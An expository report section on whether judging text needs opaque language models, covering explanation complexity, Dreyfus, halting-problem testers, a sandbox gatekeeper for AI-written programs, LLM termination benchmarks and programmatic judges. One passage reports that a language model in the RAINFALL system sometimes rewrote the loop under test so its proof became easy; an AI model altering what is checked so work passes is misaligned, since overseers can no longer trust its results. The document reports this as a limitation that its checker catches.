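Even if good judgement requires a very long description, that description could still be readable. An encyclopaedia contains millions of facts, and a reader can understand any one of them. People couldn't hold the whole policy in mind, but they could still find the entry that settled a particular case. The counting argument applies equally to opaque systems, since the file that stores a language model is a description of the model's behaviour. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure legibility, and the shortest program for a task may be harder to read than a longer one. Supporting the practical claim would require a reason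 to think that the readable version would be far longer than the opaque one, which the counting argument doesn't provide.

### The cost of explaining one decision

A customer who is refused a refund usually wants that decision explained, not the whole policy. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how much computation explaining a single decision takes for different kinds of model.

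One kind of explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts about the case that settles the verdict whatever the other facts are. Suppose the shop gives 3 points for a receipt, 2 for damage and 1 for a recent purchase, and pays a refund for 4 or more points. If a request has all three, the receipt and the damage are a sufficient reason for the refund because they guarantee 5 points, but the receipt alone is not because it guarantees only 3. For any such weighted sum, a program can find a smallest sufficient reason by adding facts, largest weight first, until the verdict is settled.

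A neural network has no such ordering, because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. With 30 facts there are over a billion sets to consider, and it may be hard to check even one of them. Barceló and colleagues proved the following results, where "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size:

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
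|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these facts settle it? | Easy | Easy | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many cases with these facts would the model approve? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For some problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed answer may require solving a problem as hard as an NP-complete one. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. No question in the table is easier for networks than for trees or weighted sums, which fits the common view that networks are harder to interpret. Trees and weighted sums can't be ranked this way, because each is easier for one of the questions.

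Combining readable parts can also make explanation hard. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), hardness results are known for collections of decision trees as well as neural networks, even when the reasons need only settle a verdict with high probability, not certainty.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar change in *neural additive models*. These models pass each fact through its own small network and add up the results, so no fact affects how another counts. Finding a smallest sufficient reason then takes a number of checks proportional to the number of facts. If each small network can take in several facts, even with a fixed limit on how many, the problem becomes as hard as it is for an unrestricted network.

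They recover fast methods by restricting how much the groups of facts overlap or by using a stricter test of sufficiency. In one example, two parts of a model both depend on a fact that the explanation leaves open. The parts contribute −2 and 3 if the fact is false, and 3 and −2 if it is true. The total is 1 either way, so the verdict cannot change. The stricter test adds the lowest contribution each part could make, which gives −4, so it rejects a sufficient explanation. Any explanation that passes the test is correct, but it may be longer than necessary.

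Under standard assumptions, the proof by Refaeli and colleagues rules out methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. This is weaker than their claim that exponential time is unavoidable in the general case, because a method's running time can grow faster than any fixed power but much more slowly than an exponential.

The difference has mattered more since October 2026. Researchers used to infer that "hard" problems take exponential time by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *An Isomorphism between Subexponential and Parameterized Complexity Theory* defines this as the hypothesis that no method solves 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, in time that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) how an OpenAI system refuted it with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic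 published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

The results in the table do not use the hypothesis. The differences between models depend on P ≠ NP, which is unproven, and on similar assumptions. Barceló and colleagues also compare networks of different depths. They show, for example, that one of the questions is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, assuming that a particular series of complexity classes keeps growing. That assumption is also unproven.

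One result that did rely on the hypothesis concerns two-layer networks. Papernotes' *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* summarizes a proof that certain checks on these networks, such as whether the output is ever positive, are hard even with few inputs. The paper used the hypothesis to conclude that the computation required must grow steeply with both network size and the number of inputs. The hardness proof still stands, but that conclusion now needs another assumption.

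These results do not show that anyone needs a neural network. If networks are hard to explain, that is a reason to avoid them where a simpler model will do. The results support the practical claim only when combined with evidence that simpler models are too weak or too big. For example, a decision tree can be too big for a rule that approves a request if an odd number of its 30 facts are true. A small network can compute this rule, but the tree needs a separate branch for each of the billion or so combinations. Explaining a decision is easy relative to the size of the tree, but a tree that large is impractical.

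The hardness results also concern finding the *smallest* explanation in the worst case. A program can instead start with all the facts and try dropping each one in turn, keeping it only if the verdict could change without it. With ten facts, this takes ten checks. The resulting explanation has no redundant facts, though a smaller one may exist. Each check can still be slow for a large network.

For text, a sufficient reason may be of little use even if it is easy to compute. The word "Canberra" does not guarantee that a reply is correct, because the rest of the reply could be "is certainly not the capital". If the other words can be anything, the only sufficient reason may be nearly the whole reply.

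### Knowledge that people cannot put into rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rule-based AI would fail because people's understanding does not consist of rules. He made this argument most famously in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), written when many researchers hoped to give computers common sense through a long list of facts and rules. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism among its five case studies.

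Suppose a shop refunds clothes that do not fit. A customer writes that a coat bought two winters ago no longer fits her daughter. Any shop assistant knows that children grow and that the rule was not meant for this. A programmer could add a time limit, but that would also exclude a customer who bought a coat in June as a Christmas present and found in December that it was too small. An exception for presents would then need a rule for recognizing presents. In Dreyfus's view this never ends, because applying any rule takes some understanding of when it applies, and rules for applying rules have the same problem. People can usually tell what matters in a situation without consulting a list because they have bodies, needs and a life among other people.

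Trained networks seem to confirm part of this. Decades of work on hand-written rules did not produce a program that could deal sensibly with arbitrary letters from customers, whereas language models do so routinely, without having been given a rule about coats. In a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid the regress of rules because they learn from examples, but doubted that they would generalize as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. Language models have neither, yet they generalize well enough to answer the customer with the coat. A follower of Dreyfus could reply that they get the results of human experience from the texts people write.

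The success of networks also shows that "unformalizable" can mean either that no formal system can contain the background knowledge or that people cannot write it down as explicit rules about coats and presents. A network is itself a formal system, so a formal system can contain whatever background knowledge the network uses. This rules out the first claim for that knowledge but leaves Dreyfus's argument for the second.

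People's inability to state a rule is a serious obstacle for a programmer working by hand, but it doesn't show that there is no rule. English speakers say "a big red ball", not "a red big ball", usually without being able to explain why, and linguists have described the pattern. Similarly, someone might extract readable rules from examples or from a trained network, even if no shop assistant could have dictated them. Dreyfus's argument gives a reason to expect many exceptions, but it does not show how many there would be or whether a readable program could store them.

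Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a different distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith called what present systems do *reckoning*, meaning calculation, however skilful. *Judgement* also requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone who judges understands that a description can be wrong about the thing it describes, cares about getting it right, and takes responsibility for acting on it. He thought that neural networks represent the world's detail better than rule-based programs do, because they don't have to divide it into neat objects and categories in advance, but that they still only reckon.

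If Smith is right, a language model that labels replies correctly does not judge them in the full sense, and neither would a readable program that gave the same labels. Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement gives no reason to prefer an opaque component, though it may be a reason to leave some decisions to people. Good reckoning could be enough for semantic judgement as this report defines it, which requires only deciding the question.

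### Trusting what nobody can check step by step

A person doing one multiplication per second would need over three hundred years to do ten billion. In Humphreys's terms, a computation of that size is essentially opaque to people. One might conclude that opacity is unavoidable in any system good enough to judge meaning, since such a system must take into account far more than a person can.

But this kind of opacity is no argument for neural networks, because a long enough list of readable rules would be opaque in the same way. Durán and Formanek attribute to Julian Newman the reply that good engineering prevents this opacity, because programmers divide software into modules and can find and correct errors in one without following all the others. They answer that modules also create opacity, since each one hides its details from people working on the rest of the program. Both points seem right,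 but a hidden detail that an engineer can look up when something goes wrong is much less of a problem than one that nobody can interpret.

Durán and Formanek's main reply is that people can have good reason to believe a result without surveying the steps that led to it. They call this *computational reliabilism* and base it on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but a reliable machine will probably make the next cup good too.

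Goldman's version does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement for computers, because a simulation can inherit faults from its parts. A model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for instance, may give misleading results if its random-number generator is not really random. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- *Verification and validation*. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements.
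- *Robustness analysis*, which tests whether quite different models give the same result. Two simulations of influenza in Italy, for example, used different descriptions of how people live and travel.
- The record of earlier successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they regard as weak evidence by itself.

They wrote about scientific simulations, and some of this evidence is harder to get for a language model that judges replies. Verification needs a specification, and nobody has one for "correct answer" in general. Robustness analysis works best if the models make different mistakes, but language models learn from much the same texts. Validation is easier. If a judge agrees with careful human labels on 970 of 1,000 randomly chosen replies, its true rate of agreement on replies of that kind is probably between 96% and 98%. This test provides little evidence about how the judge performs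 on other kinds of reply, such as those written to fool it.

This defence makes opacity acceptable in some cases without making it necessary. It also removes one reason for preferring transparent judges, since people can test transparent and opaque judges in the same way. A transparent judge still has an advantage when a test reveals an error, because someone may be able to find the rule responsible and work out which other replies it affects.

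### Was inscrutability inevitable?

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against building AI without understanding it. The essay opens with an enthusiast praising neural networks for solving problems in ways that nobody understands. Yudkowsky answers that this ignorance is a fact about people, not networks, so it cannot be what makes the networks work. On his view, alchemists found chemistry difficult because they lacked the right theory, and it became much easier once scientists had one.

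Yudkowsky granted that some opaque methods would work eventually, such as copying a human brain neuron by neuron or evolving a mind on an enormous computer. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later repost of the essay, objected that machine learning already produced algorithms that outperformed other methods even though people did not understand them. Events since then have vindicated that objection, but they have not shown that a legible method was impossible, since most of the money and effort went into training larger networks.

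In 2008, Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that some systems are just "a mass of details" and that insights powerful enough to replace the details had been rare. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them soon. The first question bears on the strong claim, and the second on the practical one.

By 2025, people who worried about AI's dangers were debating whether the inscrutability of language models had been inevitable. Those who thought so pointed out that perception and language require a system to weigh a great many uncertain clues at once. Any program that takes in a long list of numbers, weighs them and outputs probabilities will look much like a set of large matrices. They also cited Shane Legg's proof that a program able to learn every pattern up to a certain complexity must itself be about as complex. Like the counting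 argument, Legg's proof doesn't show that the program must be opaque, because a complex program can consist of readable parts.

Others thought that the way people build a system matters more than the task. Engineers who need secure software restrict themselves to methods that make proofs easy, instead of writing whatever works and trying to prove it safe afterwards. A simple-looking program can contain a mathematical problem that goes unsolved for decades, so the methods have to keep such problems out. This is good advice for software with a clear specification, but it is harder to see how to follow it when building a judge of factual replies.

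Part of the disagreement was about what should have been readable. People hoped for a readable learning algorithm that would store what it learned in a form they could inspect. Hardly anyone expected programmers to type in every fact, such as that tyres are usually black. Language models have a readable learning algorithm, but they don't store what they learn in a form people can inspect.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still hold that intelligence is understandable in principle. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the human brains that learned to chip handaxes later designed nuclear reactors, which suggests general principles instead of a separate trick for every task. It also mentions Deep Blue, a chess program that beat the best human players and whose code people can inspect and understand. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a language model may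 have no short and complete description, because the machinery behind one behaviour might be spread over a thousand places, but they think this would show only that one particular kind of mind is messy. Deep Blue is weak evidence about semantic judgement, because the rules of chess specify exactly what counts as winning.

One proposal in the 2025 debate was to make only part of a system readable. The system's model of the world could stay opaque as long as people could read its values, meaning what it is trying to achieve. People already accept this from human experts, whose knowledge they cannot check but whose aims they can ask about. Training alone would probably not produce readable values, so researchers would have to find the part of the network that contains them and replace it with something readable.

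But values refer to things in the world. "Refund customers who received faulty goods" is a readable value, but the system still has to determine from a rambling email whether the goods were faulty. If an opaque world model does that, it is making the semantic judgement, and the readable rule is only as reliable as the model's classification of goods as faulty. Separating readable values from the world model would be valuable because people could see and change what the system aims at, but an opaque component would still do the judging.

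## How well can transparent methods answer undecidable questions?

People often disagree about whether a reply is good or a refund fair, which makes it hard to compare a readable judge with an opaque one. The question of whether a program eventually stops has a definite answer and is also undecidable, so it is a good test of whether undecidability gives opaque components an advantage. Programmers have spent decades building readable tools for this question, and researchers have recently tested language models on the same programs as these tools.

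### Abstaining, erring on one side and restricting the input

Although no tester for halting works on every program, some work on many of them. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, surveys testers that may answer "I don't know" but must be right whenever they answer "yes" or "no". Every such tester answers "I don't know" for infinitely many programs. A simple one runs the program for up to a million steps. It answers "yes" if the program stops in that time, "no" if the program returns to an earlier state and so can never stop, and "I don't know" otherwise.

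A tester can also answer every time and make only one kind of mistake. If it outputs "no" wherever the simple tester would abstain, every "yes" is still right, but some "no" answers are wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. An engineer who checks pacemaker software would rather reject a good program than accept a faulty one.

The third option is to restrict the programs. If a language only allows loops that repeat a set number of times, every program in it halts. But programmers then can't write some useful programs in the language, including its own interpreter.

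### Proving that a loop stops

Running a program shows what it does on one input, whereas static analysis can cover all inputs. An analysis is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true, though it may fail to prove many true things.

To prove that a loop stops, tools usually look for a *ranking function*, a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. In the loop "while x is above 0, subtract 1 from x", that quantity is x. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use a harder example, in which x and y can start as any whole numbers:

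```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If x starts at 5 and y at −2, x takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2, and the loop stops. Since x sometimes rises, it is not a ranking function, and Li and colleagues show that no other weighted sum of x and y is either. But a proof in two phases works. On every pass −y falls by 1, so y eventually becomes positive, however low it starts. From then on x falls on every pass, so it must reach 0 or less. This covers infinitely many starting values, which no amount of testing could do. (Like most work on the subject, it ignores the limit on how large a number a computer can store.)

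The pair (−y, x) is a witness that the loop stops. A simple program can verify it by checking a few inequalities about a single pass, but finding it is harder. Older tools search through candidates of a fixed form, such as weighted sums, and a tool that tried only weighted sums would have to output "unknown" here.

In RAINFALL, a system by Li and colleagues, a language model proposes the ranking function and a symbolic checker tests it. In their worked example, the model proposes (−y, x − 2). The checker finds that when x and y are both 1, x − 2 is already negative while the loop is still running. The model receives this counterexample and proposes (−y, x), which the checker accepts. The checker also compares the program with the original, because the model sometimes changes the code. In one illustration, the model replaces x − y with x − 1, which makes the proof easy, but the proof is then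 about a different loop. A bad proposal therefore wastes time but cannot produce a false proof if the checker is correct.

### How common are the hard cases?

If testers rarely had to abstain, undecidability would make little practical difference. Mathematicians have studied how often hard cases occur among all programs of a given size, and the results depend heavily on the notation used to write the programs.

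*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) is about Turing machines whose tape has a left end. If a machine's rules are chosen at random and it has enough states, it will probably enter a new state at each of its first thousand steps, so each move is like a coin toss between left and right. Such a random walk eventually steps off the left end with probability 1, and the machine then breaks down without halting. A tester can run an n-state machine for n steps and see whether this happens. As n grows, the share of machines that the tester classifies correctly approaches 100%.

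This proof fails if the tape continues in both directions. About 13.5% of two-way machines have no rule that leads to the halting state, so a tester can still classify those. A machine with n states has 2n rules, and each rule avoids the halting state with probability n/(n + 1). The probability that all of them do is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which approaches 1/e² as n grows. In 2015, it was still unknown whether some tester can classify almost all two-way machines (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*).

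Valmari describes results like the one about one-way tapes as "an anomaly stealing the result", since most of the machines break down before doing anything interesting. The same thing would happen in a version of C++ where a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Programmers could still write any program by adding spaces, but a tester could be right about nearly all programs by always answering "halts".

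Such tricks fail in some other languages. Bienvenu and colleagues study *optimal* languages, in which every output has a program at most a fixed number of bits longer than its shortest program in any other language. They prove that for any algorithm that tries to decide halting in such a language, even a randomized one, the share of wrong or missing answers stays above some positive level as programs get longer. The proof uses the number of programs of up to n bits that halt, which has no description much shorter than n bits. An algorithm with very few errors would give a close estimate of that number, so the algorithm and a small correction would together describe the number in far fewer than n bits, which is impossible.

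Valmari proves a similar result for C++ programs and their inputs, leaving out comments and assuming unlimited memory. But the proof guarantees only a tiny share of hard cases, 1 in 2 × 256^(p+1), where p is the length in bytes of a program that the proof constructs. If that program were 1,000 bytes long, the guaranteed share would be about 1 in 10^2411. The true share may be much higher, but the theorem alone gives no reason to expect that anyone will ever meet a hard case by chance.

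### What finite evidence can confirm

When a company lets an AI assistant write and run programs, some of those programs may be deliberately hard to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that uses three rules to decide which programs may run. A program must never perform a forbidden action, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. The gatekeeper has unlimited time, but it must base each verdict on evidence that a machine can check in a finite number of steps.

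If a program breaks the first rule by performing the forbidden action, a record of the run proves it. But a record of a thousand steps without that action doesn't show what happens at step 1,001, and no system of finite evidence covers every safe program. For the other two rules, some cases of compliance and some cases of violation have no finite evidence. An unanswered request may still get an answer later, and a program that has answered a million requests may fail to answer the next.

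Pérez-Acle's clearest example uses Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (for example, 10 = 3 + 7). The program checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not such a sum, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, and the program did not perform the forbidden action in a test of a million steps. A similar program for the false conjecture that every square is below a million performed the forbidden action at step 1,001.

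The conjecture is still open. In September 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version, in which each of the two numbers has an odd number of prime factors, as 8 does (2 × 2 × 2). A preprint of 4 December, Karazoupis's *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still treats the original as unproved. So nobody can currently certify this short, readable program, and an opaque gatekeeper couldn't either. It could guess that the program is safe, and would probably be right, but a person could make the same guess.

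Pérez-Acle also characterizes which rules about a program's visible behaviour finite evidence can confirm. A rule qualifies if an algorithm can generate a list of finite records such that a program complies exactly when its behaviour includes one of them. "Writes a log entry before sending any data" qualifies, because once the program has written the entry, nothing it does later can undo its compliance. "Never sends data without a log entry" does not, because a later action could still break it. Pérez-Acle recommends the first kind of wording where possible, but the first rule allows behaviour that the second forbids, such as writing one log entry and then leaking data forever without another.

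Any sound set of rules also leaves out some safe programs. For every sound checker n bits long, there is a safe program of only about n bits that the checker never certifies. One can build it from the checker's code with the same trick used for the diagonal program in the earlier sections.

### Time limits and lists of approved programs

If the program has a time limit, the gatekeeper can settle all three rules by running it until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, as Panigrahy and Sharan found for halting. A company could therefore run the program in a sandbox, which would take roughly as long, and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it. A faster checker must sometimes abstain or err, and Pérez-Acle notes that this applies to trained classifiers too.

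But a gatekeeper rarely has to classify every program. If a company only needs to run reports built from an approved template, the gatekeeper can admit any program that fits the template and refuse the rest, including many safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can admit every program it must and refuse every forbidden one exactly when some decidable set contains all the required programs and none of the forbidden ones. The set may include or leave out safe programs that nobody needs.

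Linux loads a small extension into the core of the operating system only if its verifier can prove the extension safe. In *Proof-carrying code*, the programmer must find the proof and supply it with each program.

A simple list can exclude many safe machines. Pérez-Acle tested the list "contains no forbidden action anywhere" on all machines with a small number of states. It admitted no unsafe machines, but only 72% of the safe machines with three states and 47% of those with five. The other safe machines contained the action but never reached it. A more careful analysis would admit more of them.

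Larger simulations give some idea of how often a short test is wrong. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. At 24 instructions, an eight-step test passed 30% of the unsafe programs, a 16-step test passed 2.9%, and a 32-step test passed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more passed none of the unsafe programs, whatever their length.

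For the rule about secrets, longer tests did not remove all the errors. The test compared what a program published when the secret was 0 with what it published when the secret was 1. Even after 4,096 steps, it wrongly refused 5,434 harmless programs. Each published the same endless sequence in both cases but at different speeds, so one output was always longer than the other. A test that ignored differences in length would pass these programs, but it would also pass a program that reveals the secret by stopping its output in only one case.

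Sound methods that may abstain certified 98.2% of all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions as safe or unsafe, and made no mistakes. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. Random programs of 24 instructions are very different from the software that people or AI systems write, so these percentages don't carry over to real gatekeepers. But they do show that simple, readable methods can answer an undecidable question almost every time.

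### Language models against termination tools

The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests tools on realistic code every year, and one of its categories is termination. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the 2,328 C programs in the 2025 termination category. The models had to say whether each program stops on all possible inputs. About two thirds of the programs do.

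If a model answered that a program might run forever, it also had to supply a witness, which was a graph of the program's states with a cycle that the program can follow indefinitely. For the loop "while x is even, add 2 to x", the cycle would start at the top of the loop with x even and return there, after the program adds 2, with x still even. UAutomizer, one of the competing tools, then checked whether the program could follow the cycle.

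The scoring penalizes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "may run forever", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "may run forever", invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "may run forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Answering "terminates" is worth the risk only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. Sultan and colleagues therefore also scored the models with a vote. They collected twenty answers per program from each model and drew ten at random. If all the drawn answers other than "unknown" agreed, the model's verdict was that shared answer. Otherwise the verdict was "unknown". They repeated the draw a hundred times and averaged the scores. The highest possible score was 4,079.

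| System | Type | One answer | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | Symbolic tool | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Language model | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer | Symbolic tool | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | Language model | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | Language model | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE | Symbolic tool | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | Language model | −5,145 | 546 |

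No model matched UAutomizer's score with a single answer. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above UAutomizer but below PROTON. Voting helped the opaque models by turning many of their mistakes into abstentions. For example, Qwen3-32B's share of "unknown" verdicts rose from 2% to 23%, and its score rose by 2,670 points. The ability to abstain also makes symbolic tools useful on undecidable questions.

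The order at the top of the table is less certain than it looks. The competition gives its four groups of programs equal weight, although one group has over 1,800 programs and another, on bit-level arithmetic, has only 34. Under the scoring formula, one wrong "terminates" answer in that small group takes about 550 points off the total, more than three times PROTON's 165-point lead over GPT-5.

The two kinds of system also had very different computing resources. The symbolic tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program, four processor cores and 15 gigabytes of memory. The models ran on far more expensive hardware, with no common limit on cost, and voting multiplied the number of answers they generated. The experiment therefore compares the best scores each kind of system reached, without equalizing cost.

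Sultan and colleagues doubt that the models had memorized the answers, although the programs are public. Scores fell as programs got longer, and in a separate set of programs, changing the names of functions and variables made no difference. GPT-5 made almost no errors on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, but it failed on about 15% of programs that run several threads at once.

### Right answers without valid witnesses

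GPT-5 was usually right that a program could run forever, but only 41.4% of those correct answers came with a valid witness. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 40.7%. GPT-5's witness graphs were all well formed, but the checker rejected those that did not describe an infinite run the program could follow.

The format was part of the difficulty. For 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues asked the models for the exact condition on the inputs that makes each program run forever, such as "x is below −1 and y is above 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right condition in 87% of its attempts and a valid graph in 80%. When the conditions involved squares or products, it was right 77% of the time. The models might also have scored somewhat higher in the full competition, which accepts a witness if any one of several checkers does.

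A correct verdict without a witness can still be useful, but the user has to trust the model that produced it. With a valid witness, the user only has to trust the checker, whether the witness came from a readable tool, a language model or a lucky guess. The models' "terminates" answers earned two points each without any proof. Symbolic tools do not always have a proof either. According to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON falls back on "high-confidence" checks when it cannot show that a program runs forever.

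### Later tools combine both approaches

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and a brief search found no published test of newer models on the full set of programs. PROTON came first again in the termination results of SV-COMP (2026), followed by UAutomizer and AProVE. But the winning version, PROTON 2.1, is no longer purely symbolic. Li and colleagues report that it uses a small language model trained to suggest ranking functions.

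RAINFALL gives a language model a larger part in the search. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating programs, compared with 311 for PROTON 2.1 and about 283 for UAutomizer. RAINFALL and the symbolic part of PROTON together solved 346, so each found proofs that the other missed. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 instead, RAINFALL proved termination for more programs in less time. Their test contains only terminating programs with a single loop, so it does not measure how well RAINFALL would do in the full competition.

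These results count against the strong claim, at least where it rests on undecidability. Whether a program stops on every input is the kind of property that Rice's theorem covers. One symbolic tool beat every language model in the 2025 comparison, whereas symbolic tools should do badly if undecidable questions require an opaque component. Few users could follow a whole run of PROTON or UAutomizer, so these tools are not transparent in Lipton's strictest sense. But engineers wrote each step, and when such a tool finds a ranking function, a reader can check the argument.

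The practical claim also failed for termination in 2025, since a transparent tool matched the best models using much less computation. The 2026 results are more favourable to the claim. Language models now seem to help find proofs, though not check them, and systems without a language model may soon perform much worse than those with one.

Sultan and colleagues note that language models do worse than symbolic solvers on some *decidable* problems, such as large logic puzzles. They suggest this may be because the puzzles are artificial, whereas SV-COMP's programs resemble ordinary code. If so, a model's success depends more on how familiar a problem looks than on whether it is decidable.

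Termination may still be an unusually favourable case for transparent methods. The C language has a precise definition, so the meaning of a program does not depend on who reads it. The competition uses only programs whose correct verdict is known, which leaves out puzzles like the Goldbach program. Many programs also have a short witness, even if it is hard to find.

A proof can pass every checker and still fail to answer the intended question if the question was stated wrongly. Karazoupis wrote a formal statement that looks like Goldbach's conjecture but is easy to prove. It tests whether the sum of two primes minus the target number is 0. In the proof language Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 + 3 counts as a way of making 20. All six proof checkers accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of what Karazoupis had written. To prove that a refund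 was fair, someone would first have to define "fair", and a mistake in that definition would be much harder to notice than the one in Karazoupis's statement.

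## Can explicit programs replace a language model as a judge of text?

Testing the practical claim on ordinary text means comparing readable judges with language models on replies that people have rated. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives a general argument that transparent methods should often do well in such tests.

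### When a simple model is as accurate as a complex one

When a bank predicts which borrowers will repay their loans, many quite different models will usually make about the same number of mistakes. Rudin calls the set of models that come close to the best accuracy the *Rashomon set*, and argues that a large set probably contains a simple model. A complex model often has a simpler one near it, as a curve with many bends may lie close to a smoother curve. If the set is large enough, it includes the simpler model too.

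The evidence that simple models can match black-box models comes mostly from tables of data about lending, health and crime. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree matched the black-box models on lending data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The organizers of a competition on that data had thought that no model could be both accurate and interpretable. Another simple model was right about 72% of the time on the same data. Repayment depends on much that the bank doesn't know, so no model does very well and many do equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that, because of the way practitioners train models, noisier data increases the share of the models considered that perform about equally well (the Rashomon set).

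Rudin does not extend the argument to all of language. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she classes vision and language as "non-noisy" problems, because the same input always has the same correct answer. For example, whether a photograph contains a chair does not change. Very complex neural networks dominate these problems, and Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that some vision models with a more interpretable design were as accurate as ordinary neural networks, but these models were also neural networks.

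Judging text includes both kinds of problem. A question about Australia's capital has one right answer, but people often disagree about which of two polite letters is better. If Rudin is right, simple judges should come closest to language models where the ratings are noisiest.

### How the programs are written, filtered and combined

In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) tested programmatic judges, which are explicit programs that score or compare texts in place of a language model. They asked GPT-4o to write its judging logic as Python programs that score a reply to a question. It wrote 52, guided by six criteria: structure, relevance, readability, bias, factuality and safety. To compare two replies, each program votes for the one it scores higher. A statistical method then estimates each program's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, and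 gives more reliable programs more weight.

The system, called PAJAMA, has a newer version. For each dataset, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs, using ten criteria and ten labelled examples. They then selected and combined the programs as follows:

1. Discard any program whose text is too similar to an earlier one.
2. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and give each program a margin. If two replies score within that margin of each other, the program abstains.
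3. Test the programs on up to 500 labelled pairs, discard those that are right less than half the time, and keep the best of the rest.
4. Combine the votes of the remaining programs, again with more weight for the reliable ones.

Between 8 and 21 programs remained for each dataset. Without the written criteria, Claude's programs mostly repeated one another, and accuracy on one dataset fell from 81% to 67%.

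### One judge, line by line

One function in the 2025 version measures relevance by counting shared words. It has four steps:

1. Put the question and the reply in lower case, and remove common words such as "the" and "is".
2. If either text is now empty, return 0.
3. Turn each text into a list of numbers, with one number for each word that occurs in either text. The number is 0 if the word is missing from that text, and words that occur in only one of the texts have more weight than words that occur in both.
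4. Return the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This is 1 if the texts have the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes "capital australia". The reply "Canberra" contains neither word, so it scores 0. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contains both words and adds "Sydney". In a standard version of the weighting, each shared word has a weight of 1 and the new word has a weight of about 1.4, so the score is 2 / (√2 × √(1 + 1 + 1.4²)), or about 0.71. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" also scores 0.71. A reply that just repeats the question scores 1.

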